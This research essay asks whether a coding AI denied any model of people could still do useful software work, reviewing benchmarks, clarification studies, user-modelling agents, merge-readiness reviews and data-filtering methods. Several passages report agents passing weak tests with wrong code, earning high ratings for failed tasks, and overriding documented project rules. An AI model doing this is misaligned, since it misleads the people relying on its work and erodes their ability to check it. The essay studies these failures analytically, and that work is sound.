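Freelance markets put a price on each job, which should make it easier to compare the value of different kinds of work. In February 2025 OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a set of 1,488 tasks based on jobs that the expenses company Expensify had posted on the freelance website Upwork. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In 764 of the tasks, worth $414,775, the AI has to write the code. In the other 724, worth $585,225, it reads freelancers' proposals for solving a problem and has to pick the one that Expensify's manager picked. Writing code makes up 51 percent of the tasks and 41 percent of the money.

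The value attached to a choice between proposals is the price of the whole job, most of which was payment for writing the code. The $585,225 total is therefore not what managers were paid for choosing, and it doesn't show that the market values judgment more than coding. The numbers of tasks also reflect how OpenAI built the collection. And because OpenAI had engineers check the tasks for clarity, SWE-Lancer can't show how many freelance jobs were clear when the client posted them.

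Expensify's hiring process is more informative than the totals. Freelancers had to explain the cause of a problem and propose a solution before getting the job, and a manager who knew the product chose between the proposals. An issue that was vague when posted therefore had a fairly exact plan by the time anyone was paid to build it. A restricted coding AI could compete for such jobs, and the manager's choice would supply part of the missing specification. That choice often depends on technical questions, such as whether a fix will break something else, so an AI without human models might also be able to make some of these choices.

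### AI's effect on code and releases

If most software work only required someone to write the code, making code easier to write should lead to much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested how much of the gain in coding carries through to finished software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who began using an AI tool with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because many who appeared not to have adopted AI by the later date were probably using it privately.

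They covered tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three, as a multiple of activity before adoption.

| What the developer produced | Multiple of earlier activity |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
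| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at each later stage, which includes review, coordination and design decisions. In their model, when the supply from one stage grows by a factor of *A* and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

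[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to a small increase in supply from the stage before, and σ measures how easily that supply can replace human effort. They estimated σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for people's work. If θ is one half, for example, doubling the supply raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent because the bracket cannot fall below one half. But they got 0.25 by fitting the model to the same declining gains, so the estimate describes the pattern without confirming its cause.

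Unclear requirements could be part of the cause. A developer who can produce the overdue-invoice export in ten minutes still has to wait for somebody to decide how to handle disputed invoices. But the figures have several other explanations. The largest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits, mostly happens before anybody else sees the work, and may just reflect agents writing long-winded code or making bigger changes. Reviewers have limited time even when they know exactly what a change should do. The units also account for some of the decline. A developer who fixes three times as many faults in one project has still worked on one project, and a team that releases monthly still makes one release a month, however much code it writes.

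The model's first stage is writing lines of code, so it leaves out any time people spent beforehand deciding what to build. If AI had made that time a larger part of the job, the only sign in the records would be fewer commits than there might otherwise have been.

Evidence from customers bears more directly on the question. Demirer and colleagues also followed new software in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared in most of these places from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them, and a growing share had almost no users. We would expect this if developers were quickly building things nobody had asked for, but also if the apps were badly made or customers needed more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The data also don't cover software for a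 company's internal use, such as the wholesaler's invoicing program, where the users are known and somebody has usually asked for the change.

All the tools in the study used general models. With a restricted coding AI, the drop between code and releases might be even larger if people had to explain more to it, or smaller if reviewers could trust its work more easily, as Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument suggests.

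### Different shares of tasks, time and money

Combining the ratings of issue reports with the maintenance survey gives a rough estimate that **between a third and three-fifths of tasks** arrive in a state that an experienced developer could build from. The high end assumes that all paid work is as clear as the SWE-bench reports, 62 percent of which were usable under OpenAI's harsh rule. The low end assumes that none of the enhancements users ask for arrive with a usable description and that the other 58 percent of maintenance is as clear as those reports, which gives 62 percent of 58 percent, or about 36 percent. The estimate can't be more exact because it combines a 1970s survey of effort with 2024 ratings of open-source reports. A restricted coding AI could probably use fewer of the descriptions than a developer could.

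The share of time spent on well-specified work is much lower. Microsoft's developers spent between 20 and 37 percent of their time on coding and debugging, depending on the survey and on whether we include testing. If 36 to 62 percent of that time went to well-specified tasks, those tasks took **between 7 and 23 percent of their total time**. Even this range may be too high, since clear tasks usually take less time than vague ones.

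The measures give different results for the ticket about overdue invoices. Suppose an analyst spends two days asking the branch heads and the finance department what they need, and a programmer then builds the export in half a day. The programmer has completed one whole task from a specification, but building took only a fifth of the total time. If an AI builds the export in ten minutes instead, the task count stays the same, while building's share of the time falls to almost nothing.

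The share of pay that goes to building to specifications depends on whose pay we count. It is about 5 percent of pay in the two occupations if only people with the title of programmer do this work, but could be as high as 23 percent if we divide developers' pay in the same way as their time. A contractor who charges the wholesaler one price for the finished export is also paid for the two days of questions, but a company selling a restricted coding AI could charge only for the half day, and would have to charge less than the programmer does.

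## What a coding AI loses when it cannot infer what people mean

If only a third to three-fifths of programming tasks arrive with a usable description, programmers have to fill gaps in the rest. They can ask the requester, look for clues in the code, or infer what the requester probably meant. A restricted coding AI could still do the first two, but inferring what someone meant usually takes some model of that person.

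### One test and two programs

Suppose the wholesaler wants a program that checks the dates people type into a form. Program A accepts only dates in ISO format, such as 2026-10-07. Program B also accepts American dates, such as 10/07/2026. The wholesaler supplies one test, which requires the program to accept 2026-10-07. Both programs pass, so a literal reader gives each a probability of 1/2.

A reader who asks why the client chose that test can do better. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, built this reasoning into a program synthesizer, which constructs programs automatically from examples. They borrowed it from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out more than a speaker literally says. To apply their method to the dates, assume that the client can only show dates the program should accept. The calculation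 then has three steps:

1. **The literal reader.** Given an ISO date, this reader assigns 1/2 to each program. Given an American date, it assigns 1 to program B, because A would reject that date.
2. **The speaker.** The model assumes that clients choose each test in proportion to the chance that a literal reader would then pick the right program. A client who wants A can only show an ISO date, so the probability of that choice is 1. For a client who wants B, an ISO date scores 1/2 and an American date scores 1. Dividing each score by their total, 3/2, gives 1/3 for the ISO date and 2/3 for the American one.
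3. **The pragmatic reader.** This reader compares how likely each client was to show an ISO date. The two programs were equally likely at the start, so P(A | ISO) = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

The answer depends on what else the client could have shown. Suppose the client may also supply an American date that the program should reject. That date would be a better test for a client who wants A, because it would rule out B completely. The speaker model then gives the ISO date a probability of 1/3 whether the client wants A or B, so the pragmatic reader again gives each program a probability of 1/2. Real test suites usually include inputs that a program should reject, so a programmer who sees a single ISO date shouldn't conclude much from it.

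Pu and colleagues tested their synthesizer on people with no special training. The programs could draw 17,976 different patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid. Each of 48 participants had to get two robots to reproduce ten patterns by placing a few symbols, and the robot displayed its best guess after each one. One robot read the symbols literally, while the other, the pragmatic robot, modeled the person placing them. Participants needed 2.8 more symbols on average with the literal robot, and 77 percent found the pragmatic robot easier. Several explained that they had to place pebbles around the outside before the literal robot got the size right, but could just mark the corners for the pragmatic one.

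Pu and colleagues also tried a robot that had no model of a speaker, only a hand-written preference for patterns with fewer symbols and fewer kinds of symbol. It needed 3.8 symbols on average, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic robot. However, a simulated speaker chose the symbols in this comparison, so well that even the literal robot did not do significantly worse than the pragmatic one. To write the preference, someone also had to know in advance which patterns were likely. Similar preferences for business software would have to cover much of what businesses tend to want.

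The speaker in step 2 predicts which example a person will choose, so it counts as a human model under the wide definition, and the strictest bar would remove it. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument gives little reason to go that far. They worry about a system that can predict what its judges will approve of, whereas this speaker is a one-line rule. Pu and colleagues derived it from the list of programs and the examples that fit each one, without any data about people, and it would describe a machine choosing examples just as well. Garrabrant's later worry about inspecting a system's thinking hardly applies either, because a programmer wrote the formula down and anyone can read it.

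The case for barring a coding AI from modeling users gets stronger when a neural network has to learn how they choose examples. Calculating exactly what a user means by their examples requires a complete list of possible programs and examples, which nobody could compile for ordinary software. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) uses neural networks instead, but developers can't directly read what a network has learned about the people who choose the examples.

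### Withheld information and missing ability

The two robots in the grid study worked under the same rules, and only one of them modeled the user. The study therefore tested what the ability to model people is worth. Larger experiments on coding agents mostly test something else. They give a general model a full description of a task, give the same model a vague description, and report the difference. If S is the share of tasks solved, they measure:

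S(full description, general AI) − S(vague description, general AI)

The cost of restricting the AI, for a vague ticket, is a different quantity:

S(vague description, general AI) − S(vague description, restricted AI)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general coding AI solves 80 of 100 tickets with full descriptions and 50 with vague ones. The loss measured in an experiment would be 30 tickets. A restricted coding AI might solve only 20 of the vague tickets, if the general AI solved the other 30 by correctly guessing what people meant. Or it might solve the same 50, if the missing details are arbitrary choices that no reader could infer, such as the length of a grace period. It could also solve fewer than 80 of the tickets with full descriptions, since ordinary reading relies on some idea of what a writer is trying to say.

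Experiments that withhold information from a general model may understate how much a restricted coding AI would lose, because the general model fills some gaps from its knowledge of people. They may also overstate the loss, because general models often guess when they should ask, while developers could train a restricted AI to stop whenever two candidate programs give different outputs. Clients who knew about the restriction would also write more down.

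### Shortened bug reports

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a typical experiment of this kind before the work on CLARITI. They took the 500 clearer issue reports in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o shorten each one, mainly by removing code snippets and error messages. Agents then received either the full report, the short report alone, or the short report with a simulated user to question. GPT-4o played the user. It had the full report and a list of the files that needed changing, and it answered "I don't have that information" when neither contained the answer.

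Agents solved up to 74 percent more tasks when their instructions required them to ask questions than when they had the short report alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate on full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80 percent of theirs, and Llama 3.1 reached only 54 percent. Asking questions thus let the better models recover most of the loss without guessing what the reporter meant.

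The agents rarely asked questions unless the instructions told them to. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full and short reports and let each model decide whether it needed help. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, even when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but it still failed to ask questions on about 18 percent of the short reports under that prompt, and on about 44 percent when the prompt merely allowed questions. These models had learned from human writing and could presumably have predicted that a user would want to be asked. They probably failed to ask because their training rewarded finishing the task. Removing an AI's ability to model people would neither cause nor fix that problem.

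Knowing what to ask is harder to separate from knowing about people. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked about behavior they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know. With a written rule, a restricted coding AI could also search the code before asking, just as similar rules might replace CLARITI's model of users.

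Some of the agents' success with short reports came from internal knowledge rather than from questions or inference. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes used such knowledge to fill in missing details, and they could not rule out that models had seen the solutions in training.

The wording of a report may also matter less than these results suggest. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analyzed Qwen3-Coder's attempts at 45,769 tasks. They predicted success from the accepted solution, the size and layout of the project, and the wording of the task description. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen solved task above an unsolved one, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions based on the solution and the project had an AUC of 0.861, and adding the description's wording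 raised it only to 0.863. The wording alone gave 0.599. Tasks were hard mainly when the solution was scattered across many places or the project was large.

But Al-Haque and Johnson's measures of language cover features such as sentence structure and ambiguous pronouns. A short, clear ticket would score well on them even if it left out disputed invoices. The language of the description also mattered more for moderately difficult tasks. In 70 percent of those cases, it supplied at least one of the five strongest influences on the prediction. The study shows that much of the difficulty in fixing software is technical, but it doesn't measure how much an agent loses when the description leaves out what somebody wanted.

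### An agent that models the user

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to add a human model to a coding agent. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The system pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. When the coding agent is unsure what the user wants, it sends the second agent a question and the current conversation. The second agent searches its records of the user and returns advice, such as which software library the user prefers. It updates those records after each session.

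Those records have three levels. The lowest stores complete past conversations. The middle level holds an analysis of each session, including the user's intent, emotional state and coding preferences. The highest combines these into an overall profile of the user's preferences and communication style. Together, the records are plainly a model of a human, so the safety argument for a ban on such models and the commercial argument against it both apply.

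Zhou and colleagues tested the system on two sets of vague tasks, Ambig-SWE and one they built themselves. They call theirs stateful because agents have access to earlier sessions. To build it, they derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real conversations between developers and coding agents, and gave each profile a history of 20 sessions, which GPT-5 edited to fit the profile. A language model then played each developer while agents worked on vague versions of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. A developer whose profile called for few words might answer only one question, and might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many at once.

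With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the results were:

| Tasks | Coding agent alone | With the agent that models the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous issues | 51.9% | 63.4% |
| Stateful benchmark | 18.1% | 59.7% |

The introduction to the February 2026 version of the preprint gives different figures for the stateful benchmark, 13.5 and 57.4 percent. The gain is more than 40 percentage points in both pairs, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

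The gain of 11.5 points on the ambiguous issues is a better guide to ordinary work than the larger gain on the stateful benchmark. Zhou and colleagues designed the stateful benchmark so that agents would need the user's history, and the simulated users could penalize an agent that ignored it. The ambiguous issues were scored with the original SWE-bench tests, which check whether a program is correct but not whether it suits a developer's taste, so much of the gain there probably came from getting technical information out of difficult users more efficiently. The advantage would have been smaller with a client who simply answered the agent's questions.

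Another comparison comes closer to separating the effect of modeling the user from the effect of having information about the user. Zhou and colleagues gave a coding agent a tool for searching the same past conversations, but no partner to interpret them. With all three coding models they tried, it did worse than an agent that had such a partner. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, access to the history lowered the success rate from 18.7 to 14.4 percent. They concluded that agents need to turn raw conversations into definite preferences and constraints.

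Even this comparison doesn't isolate the ability to model people. The agent with the search tool was a general model, which could have interpreted the conversations itself. The extra material may have distracted it from writing code. In a preliminary run by Zhou and colleagues on 100 tasks, a single agent that handled both the coding and the user model solved only 27 percent. So part of the benefit came from dividing the work between two agents. A restricted coding AI could also have a partner that searched technical records for it.

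Zhou and colleagues then gave the system to 17 professional developers, who used it on their own work for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, the user-modeling agent made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74 percent of them unchanged and another 12 percent with changes, for the reported total of 86 percent. The researchers had no control group and didn't collect the code, so the study can't show that accepting the suggestions led to better software.

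Many of the suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function and keeping edits small, also seem easy to replace. One developer said the system "helps me explicitly write out rules I already have in my previous conversations." A company could write such rules in a file once and give them to a restricted coding AI. The system saves people the work of writing that file, which is useful, but a much smaller advantage than the benchmark results imply.

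The simulated users rated each session from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent that modeled them raised the average rating from 2.57 to 3.62. It also raised the share of sessions in which the agent failed the task but still got a high rating, from 8.8 to 21.5 percent. These ratings are relevant to the safety argument, and Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument predicts this kind of result.

Zhou and colleagues examined 44 of these sessions by hand and concluded that the agent had not misled the users. They found that 61 percent of the high ratings were for careful investigation and 39 percent were for clear communication and visible progress. Even without deception, a client who is happy with a failed repair may stop looking for the fault. The ratings came from language models, so they are weak evidence about how people would respond.

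Satisfaction is even less informative when nobody tests the software. In *Towards Conversational Development Environments*, Gallaba, Arabat and colleagues (2025) used several agents with theory-of-mind abilities to question people about what they wanted and then write requirements. A panel of language models rated these requirements above those from a single model, and their vocabulary was eight times as rich. The multi-agent approach also took more than ten times as many model calls. But richer vocabulary doesn't make a specification more useful, and the researchers didn't build programs from the requirements.

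### Requirements that the client doesn't know about

In these experiments, somebody always knows what the software should do, and the agent has to find out. But clients may not know themselves, as Brooks observed. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where the client's understanding is incomplete but the project contains the missing facts.

In the paper's main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. If the module simply retries, it will charge many customers twice. The agent can avoid this by reading the records and making the module check whether the first payment succeeded before retrying.

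Liu and colleagues looked at 100 real conversations between people and coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction left out a requirement that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52 percent could have been inferred from the project itself. A restricted coding AI would have access to clues in the project, such as those in a payment log, even without a model of the shop's owner.

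The researchers then built 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, each with five requirements that the agent could discover from code, records or experiments. Agents received either the client's first instruction, which covered at most two of the requirements, or a complete one, and had to meet all five to succeed. Agents given the partial instruction could submit up to four times. After each failure, a simulated client described a visible consequence, such as a customer's complaint about a double charge.

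The agent was also tested in a literal condition, with a prompt to treat the instruction as the complete specification and infer nothing beyond it. The table shows success rates for four of the eight strongest models.

| Model | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial, after four attempts | Literal, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 3.1% |
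| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 3.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 18.8% |

For all eight models, success on the first attempt fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instruction was partial. These are recent general models with their knowledge of people intact, so that knowledge evidently doesn't prevent an agent from building the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues call the ability to meet the real requirements from a partial instruction "outcome alignment," and found it largely missing.

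The literal condition is a poor model of a restricted coding AI because it removes too much. Agents in that condition were told not to draw any conclusions beyond the instruction, including conclusions from payment records. A restricted AI could examine the records as thoroughly as any other system, but it would have difficulty recognizing that a double charge is a fault unless the project documented a rule such as one charge per order. Liu and colleagues required each of their projects to document such a rule in some discoverable form.

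Their audit of 100 failures supports this reading. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required:

- In 25, it replaced a rule that the project documented with one of its own.
- In 21, its own test run displayed the violation, but it never fixed the fault.
- In 11, it repaired the case the client had reported and missed the general rule.
- In 10, it followed the client's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
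- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have settled the question.

Most of the other failures were breakdowns such as repeating the same action endlessly. Better models of the client would not have fixed many of these errors. In the ten cases where the client was mistaken, deferring less would have helped.

Liu and colleagues made every requirement discoverable from the project, so their tasks exclude requirements that can't be found there, which are the hardest for a restricted AI. For example, the wholesaler's code and records may not reveal that branch heads are embarrassed to phone customers who have already paid. The other 48 percent of useful follow-up requirements in the real conversations presumably include some that depend on such facts, as well as changes of mind that no system could have predicted.

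### When the agent gets the answers and still fails

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on building a whole project from a vague request. They took 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages and wrote a detailed requirements document for each, averaging 6,764 tokens (words or parts of words). They then cut each document to a request of about 276 tokens. Agents could ask up to 16 questions, which a language model answered using only a fixed list of the missing requirements. The agents never saw the original code.

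Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, 38.2 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 37.2 percent. But GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing requirements, 73.7 percent against 69.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. No model got more than 13 of the 480 projects completely right.

Some agents failed because they didn't ask the right questions, but many had the information and didn't use it properly. For 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues added all the available answers to the request before work began, and four of the six models still did worse than with the full document. Another model, GLM-5.1, recovered more requirements when it could ask 24 questions instead of 16, but its pass rate fell from 37.4 to 34.4 percent.

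Peng and colleagues got a much larger improvement by changing the form of the information. They put runnable example tests in GLM-5.1's workspace, although it could already get their contents by asking. Its pass rate rose from 37.4 to 61.8 percent, while the share of requirements it recovered fell slightly. The agent could now run its program, see which example failed and correct the fault. A restricted coding AI could use the examples in the same way. Someone still has to produce them, though. For the wholesaler's export, an analyst or branch head would have to work through sample invoices.

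### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

In nearly all these experiments, success means passing tests. Tests capture only part of what people want, so a system that optimizes for them can find programs that pass but do the wrong thing. The problem grows as tasks get harder. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5 percent of incorrect ones. If 10 percent of an agent's attempts at an easy task are correct, then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69 percent, of its passing attempts are correct. If only 1 percent of its attempts at a harder task are correct, the figure falls to 17 percent, so an agent that keeps trying until something passes will usually deliver an incorrect program.

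Weak tests had already inflated scores on the original SWE-bench. Al-Haque and Johnson cite two independent audits that found many supposed successes in which the issue contained the solution or the tests were too weak to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Success rates fell by more than half once the auditors removed those cases.

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on how an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but reviewers judged none of it ready to merge into the project. METR estimated that even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of an experienced developer's time. Common faults included missing tests, poor documentation and breaches of the project's formatting rules.

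In a larger review in March 2026, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects judged 296 changes written by AI agents running on models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted for how strict maintainers are with human work, since they approved only 68 percent of the original human solutions, which the projects had already accepted.

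METR sorted the reasons for rejection into failures of the main function, damage to other code, and poor code quality. Many of these faults are visible without a model of the maintainer:

| Reason for rejection | What an AI would need to avoid it |
|---|---|
| The change breaks other code | Tests of the wider project and a search for code that depends on the change |
| Tests or documentation are missing | The project's written rules and its past changes |
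| Formatting is wrong | An automatic formatting tool |
| The code is clumsy or unlike the code around it | Mostly comparison with existing code; sometimes a sense of what a reader will find confusing |
| The change doesn't do what the issue asked | An exact description, or an inference about what the reporter meant |

So a restricted coding AI could avoid most of the listed faults if it read the project carefully enough. It would have more trouble when maintainers reject a correct program because they want something else. For example, the code did not determine what the scikit-learn maintainers would do with their unused setting. A general model might predict such a choice from similar decisions in other projects, but a restricted AI would need a written policy or an answer from the maintainers.

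The agents in METR's reviews also had no chance to respond to criticism, although maintainers usually ask for corrections before they reject a change. A restricted coding AI could follow an instruction such as "Add a test for empty input" without knowing why the maintainer cares. But each round of corrections takes a reviewer's time, and a company whose reviewers cost more than its AI will prefer the system that needs fewer rounds.

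## Whether a capable coding AI can be trained without learning about people

A restricted coding AI might be worth having even if it needs more rounds of review than its rivals, but someone would first have to train it. Today's coding models are trained in stages, and they can learn about people at every stage. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and code. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and reward it for results such as passing tests (reinforcement learning).

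### Traces of people in code

Skeptics can start from the concession in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the people who set them. Business software reveals much more. The wholesaler's invoicing program might contain a function called "polite_reminder", a comment that Dave in accounts wants the list sorted by branch, and a commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a recorded change) explaining that staff kept pressing the wrong button. Its screen layout reflects what people do most often, and even the 30 days' grace it gives customers reflects somebody's guess about how they would react to an earlier demand.

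Programmers leave traces of themselves in their code even when they write nothing about people. In 2015 Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained software to identify who wrote entries in Code Jam, Google's programming contest. The contestants had solved the same problems, so the subject of the code couldn't identify them. The software converted each entry into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest inside one another. It then measured how the author named things, used spaces and tabs, and structured the code, including how deeply they nested its parts. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, learned which combinations of these habits went with which author.

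With nine entries from each person, the software picked the right author out of 1,600 about 94 percent of the time. Scrambling the names and stripping the comments with a standard tool barely reduced its accuracy, because the code's structure remained. Code written for harder problems was also easier to attribute, so an AI developer can't avoid these traces by training only on advanced work.

Recognizing somebody's habits is very different from knowing what they want, but pretraining does reward a model for picking up habits. Suppose half the programmers in a collection name their loop counters "i" 90 percent of the time and "n" otherwise, while the other half do the reverse. A model that ignores who is writing must give each name a probability of 1/2, which costs it one bit of error per choice. If it can tell from earlier lines which kind of programmer wrote the file, its average cost falls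 to:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Training reduces this prediction error, so it pushes the model to keep track of the author. In this example, the model only has to notice the earlier counters, which takes little understanding of people. Understanding people helps more with comments and commit messages, which a model predicts better if it can anticipate when a programmer will apologize for a shortcut or complain about a customer.

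Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that the best way to do some tasks might be to copy parts of human thinking, and that those parts might contain information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. Readable code may be an example. Conventions such as short functions and clear names exist because people have limited memory and patience. An AI can learn these conventions as rules, but a programmer who knows the reason for them can also tell when to break them.

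These arguments are strongest against the strictest restriction, which rules out any model of a person. They are weaker against a restriction that rules out only general psychology, because an AI could learn many habits from code without learning how people reason or react.

### Training on code alone

The simplest way to keep a model from reading about people is to train it only on code. The best-known early example is AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022 after pretraining it on public code from GitHub and fine-tuning it on programming contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest. In simulated contests with more than 5,000 entrants, it ranked on average in the top 54 percent, roughly level with the median competitor.

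DeepMind also pretrained smaller versions of AlphaCode on different collections, and code in many programming languages gave better results than a collection of mostly ordinary text. But AlphaCode was not a restricted coding AI, because the GitHub files included comments and the contest problems were in English, often with a little story. Nobody tested what it had learned about people, because DeepMind wasn't trying to remove anything.

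Luo, Zheng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025). They trained 117 models on code alone, 117 on a mixture with 30 percent ordinary text, and 117 on a mixture with 70 percent. The models had between 200 million and 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then measured how well each model predicted 6.3 million tokens of production code outside its training data. Ordinary text improved predictions when code and computing power were scarce, but worsened them when both were more plentiful.

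A much smaller experiment fits the low end of that pattern. *FastDraft* (2024) describes small models trained on about 10 billion tokens. Those with a higher proportion of text in their training data did better on a coding test.

The results from Luo and colleagues are encouraging for a restricted coding AI, but they also show that the supply of code is a problem. At one large computing budget, a model trained on 150 tokens of code per parameter did better than one trained on 20, the usual ratio for ordinary text. At 150 tokens per parameter, their whole collection of 896 billion tokens would be enough for a model of only about 6 billion parameters. They think code is so repetitive that a model must train on a lot of it to encounter anything new.

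Predicting the next token of code is also easier than carrying out a ticket. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) compares mixtures on actual tasks, for a family of coding models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | Code only | 70% code, 20% text, 10% mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Common coding tests | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| BigCodeBench, a harder coding test | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| School mathematics in words | 23.8 | 64.5 |
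| General knowledge | 42.8 | 62.9 |

The report's text calls the mixture the best of those tried and suggests that text and mathematics may help with code, but the code-only model scored slightly higher on both coding tests. It did far worse on math word problems, which required turning a description of a situation into a calculation. The ticket about overdue invoices is more like those problems than like a half-finished function. Alibaba built the released Qwen2.5-Coder on its general Qwen2.5 model, and if the trial runs started there too, even the "code-only" model had already been trained on plenty of ordinary text.

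### Filtering what a model reads

A developer can instead keep ordinary text and delete the parts about people. Researchers have developed filters that delete text by topic, mainly to keep dangerous science out of AI models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, a milder version also used a small language model to keep harmless documents that the list alone would have removed.

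The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, to check that it was gone. The models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models in which the knowledge had only been suppressed after pretraining. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A coding AI that had read nothing about people could likewise learn about them from the wholesaler's emails, so its developer would also have to control what it read at work. But a client could also supply a few social facts when a job needed them, without the AI learning them in training.

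Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. They marked individual tokens as medical, then either hid those tokens or prevented the model from learning to predict them. For their largest models, this was far more effective than discarding whole documents. A model trained on everything could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

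Fragments of text can teach a model more than their length suggests. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases in a few of its training documents, even though its makers had selected documents in English. A model could similarly learn about people from comments scattered through technical files.

Neither team tried to remove knowledge of people, which would be much harder to remove than knowledge of biology or medicine. A filter would have to discard most fiction, journalism, letters and online discussion. It would also have to handle technical writing, since a manual may warn that users often forget to save their work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Research on loss aversion and anchoring, which Skladany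 wants to exclude, is of the first kind. But a model could learn from almost anything people write that a branch head would probably dislike making an awkward phone call.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering also depends on correct labels, and nobody could label every sentence that reveals something about people. Another approach lets the model read everything but stores the unwanted knowledge in a part of the network that developers can delete. During training, gradients determine how each parameter changes to reduce the model's errors. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to mask these gradients so that a chosen kind of text changes only a chosen part of the network.

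Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small group of parameters in each layer. Articles about biology could change only this group. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the group off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

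The method partly corrects for missing labels, because unlabeled text on the unwanted subject tends to change the reserved parameters too. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the rest of the model had learned only as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1 percent as many. That is promising for a subject as hard to label as people. But their models were tiny, and a model's knowledge of people would surely need far more room than the one attention unit in 32 they reserved for biology.

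*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) added a separate module for each of several subjects. After a single training run, a company can switch the modules on or off for different customers. One module held Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer who could put models of people in such a module could sell both a general coding AI and a restricted one, and compare the two directly.

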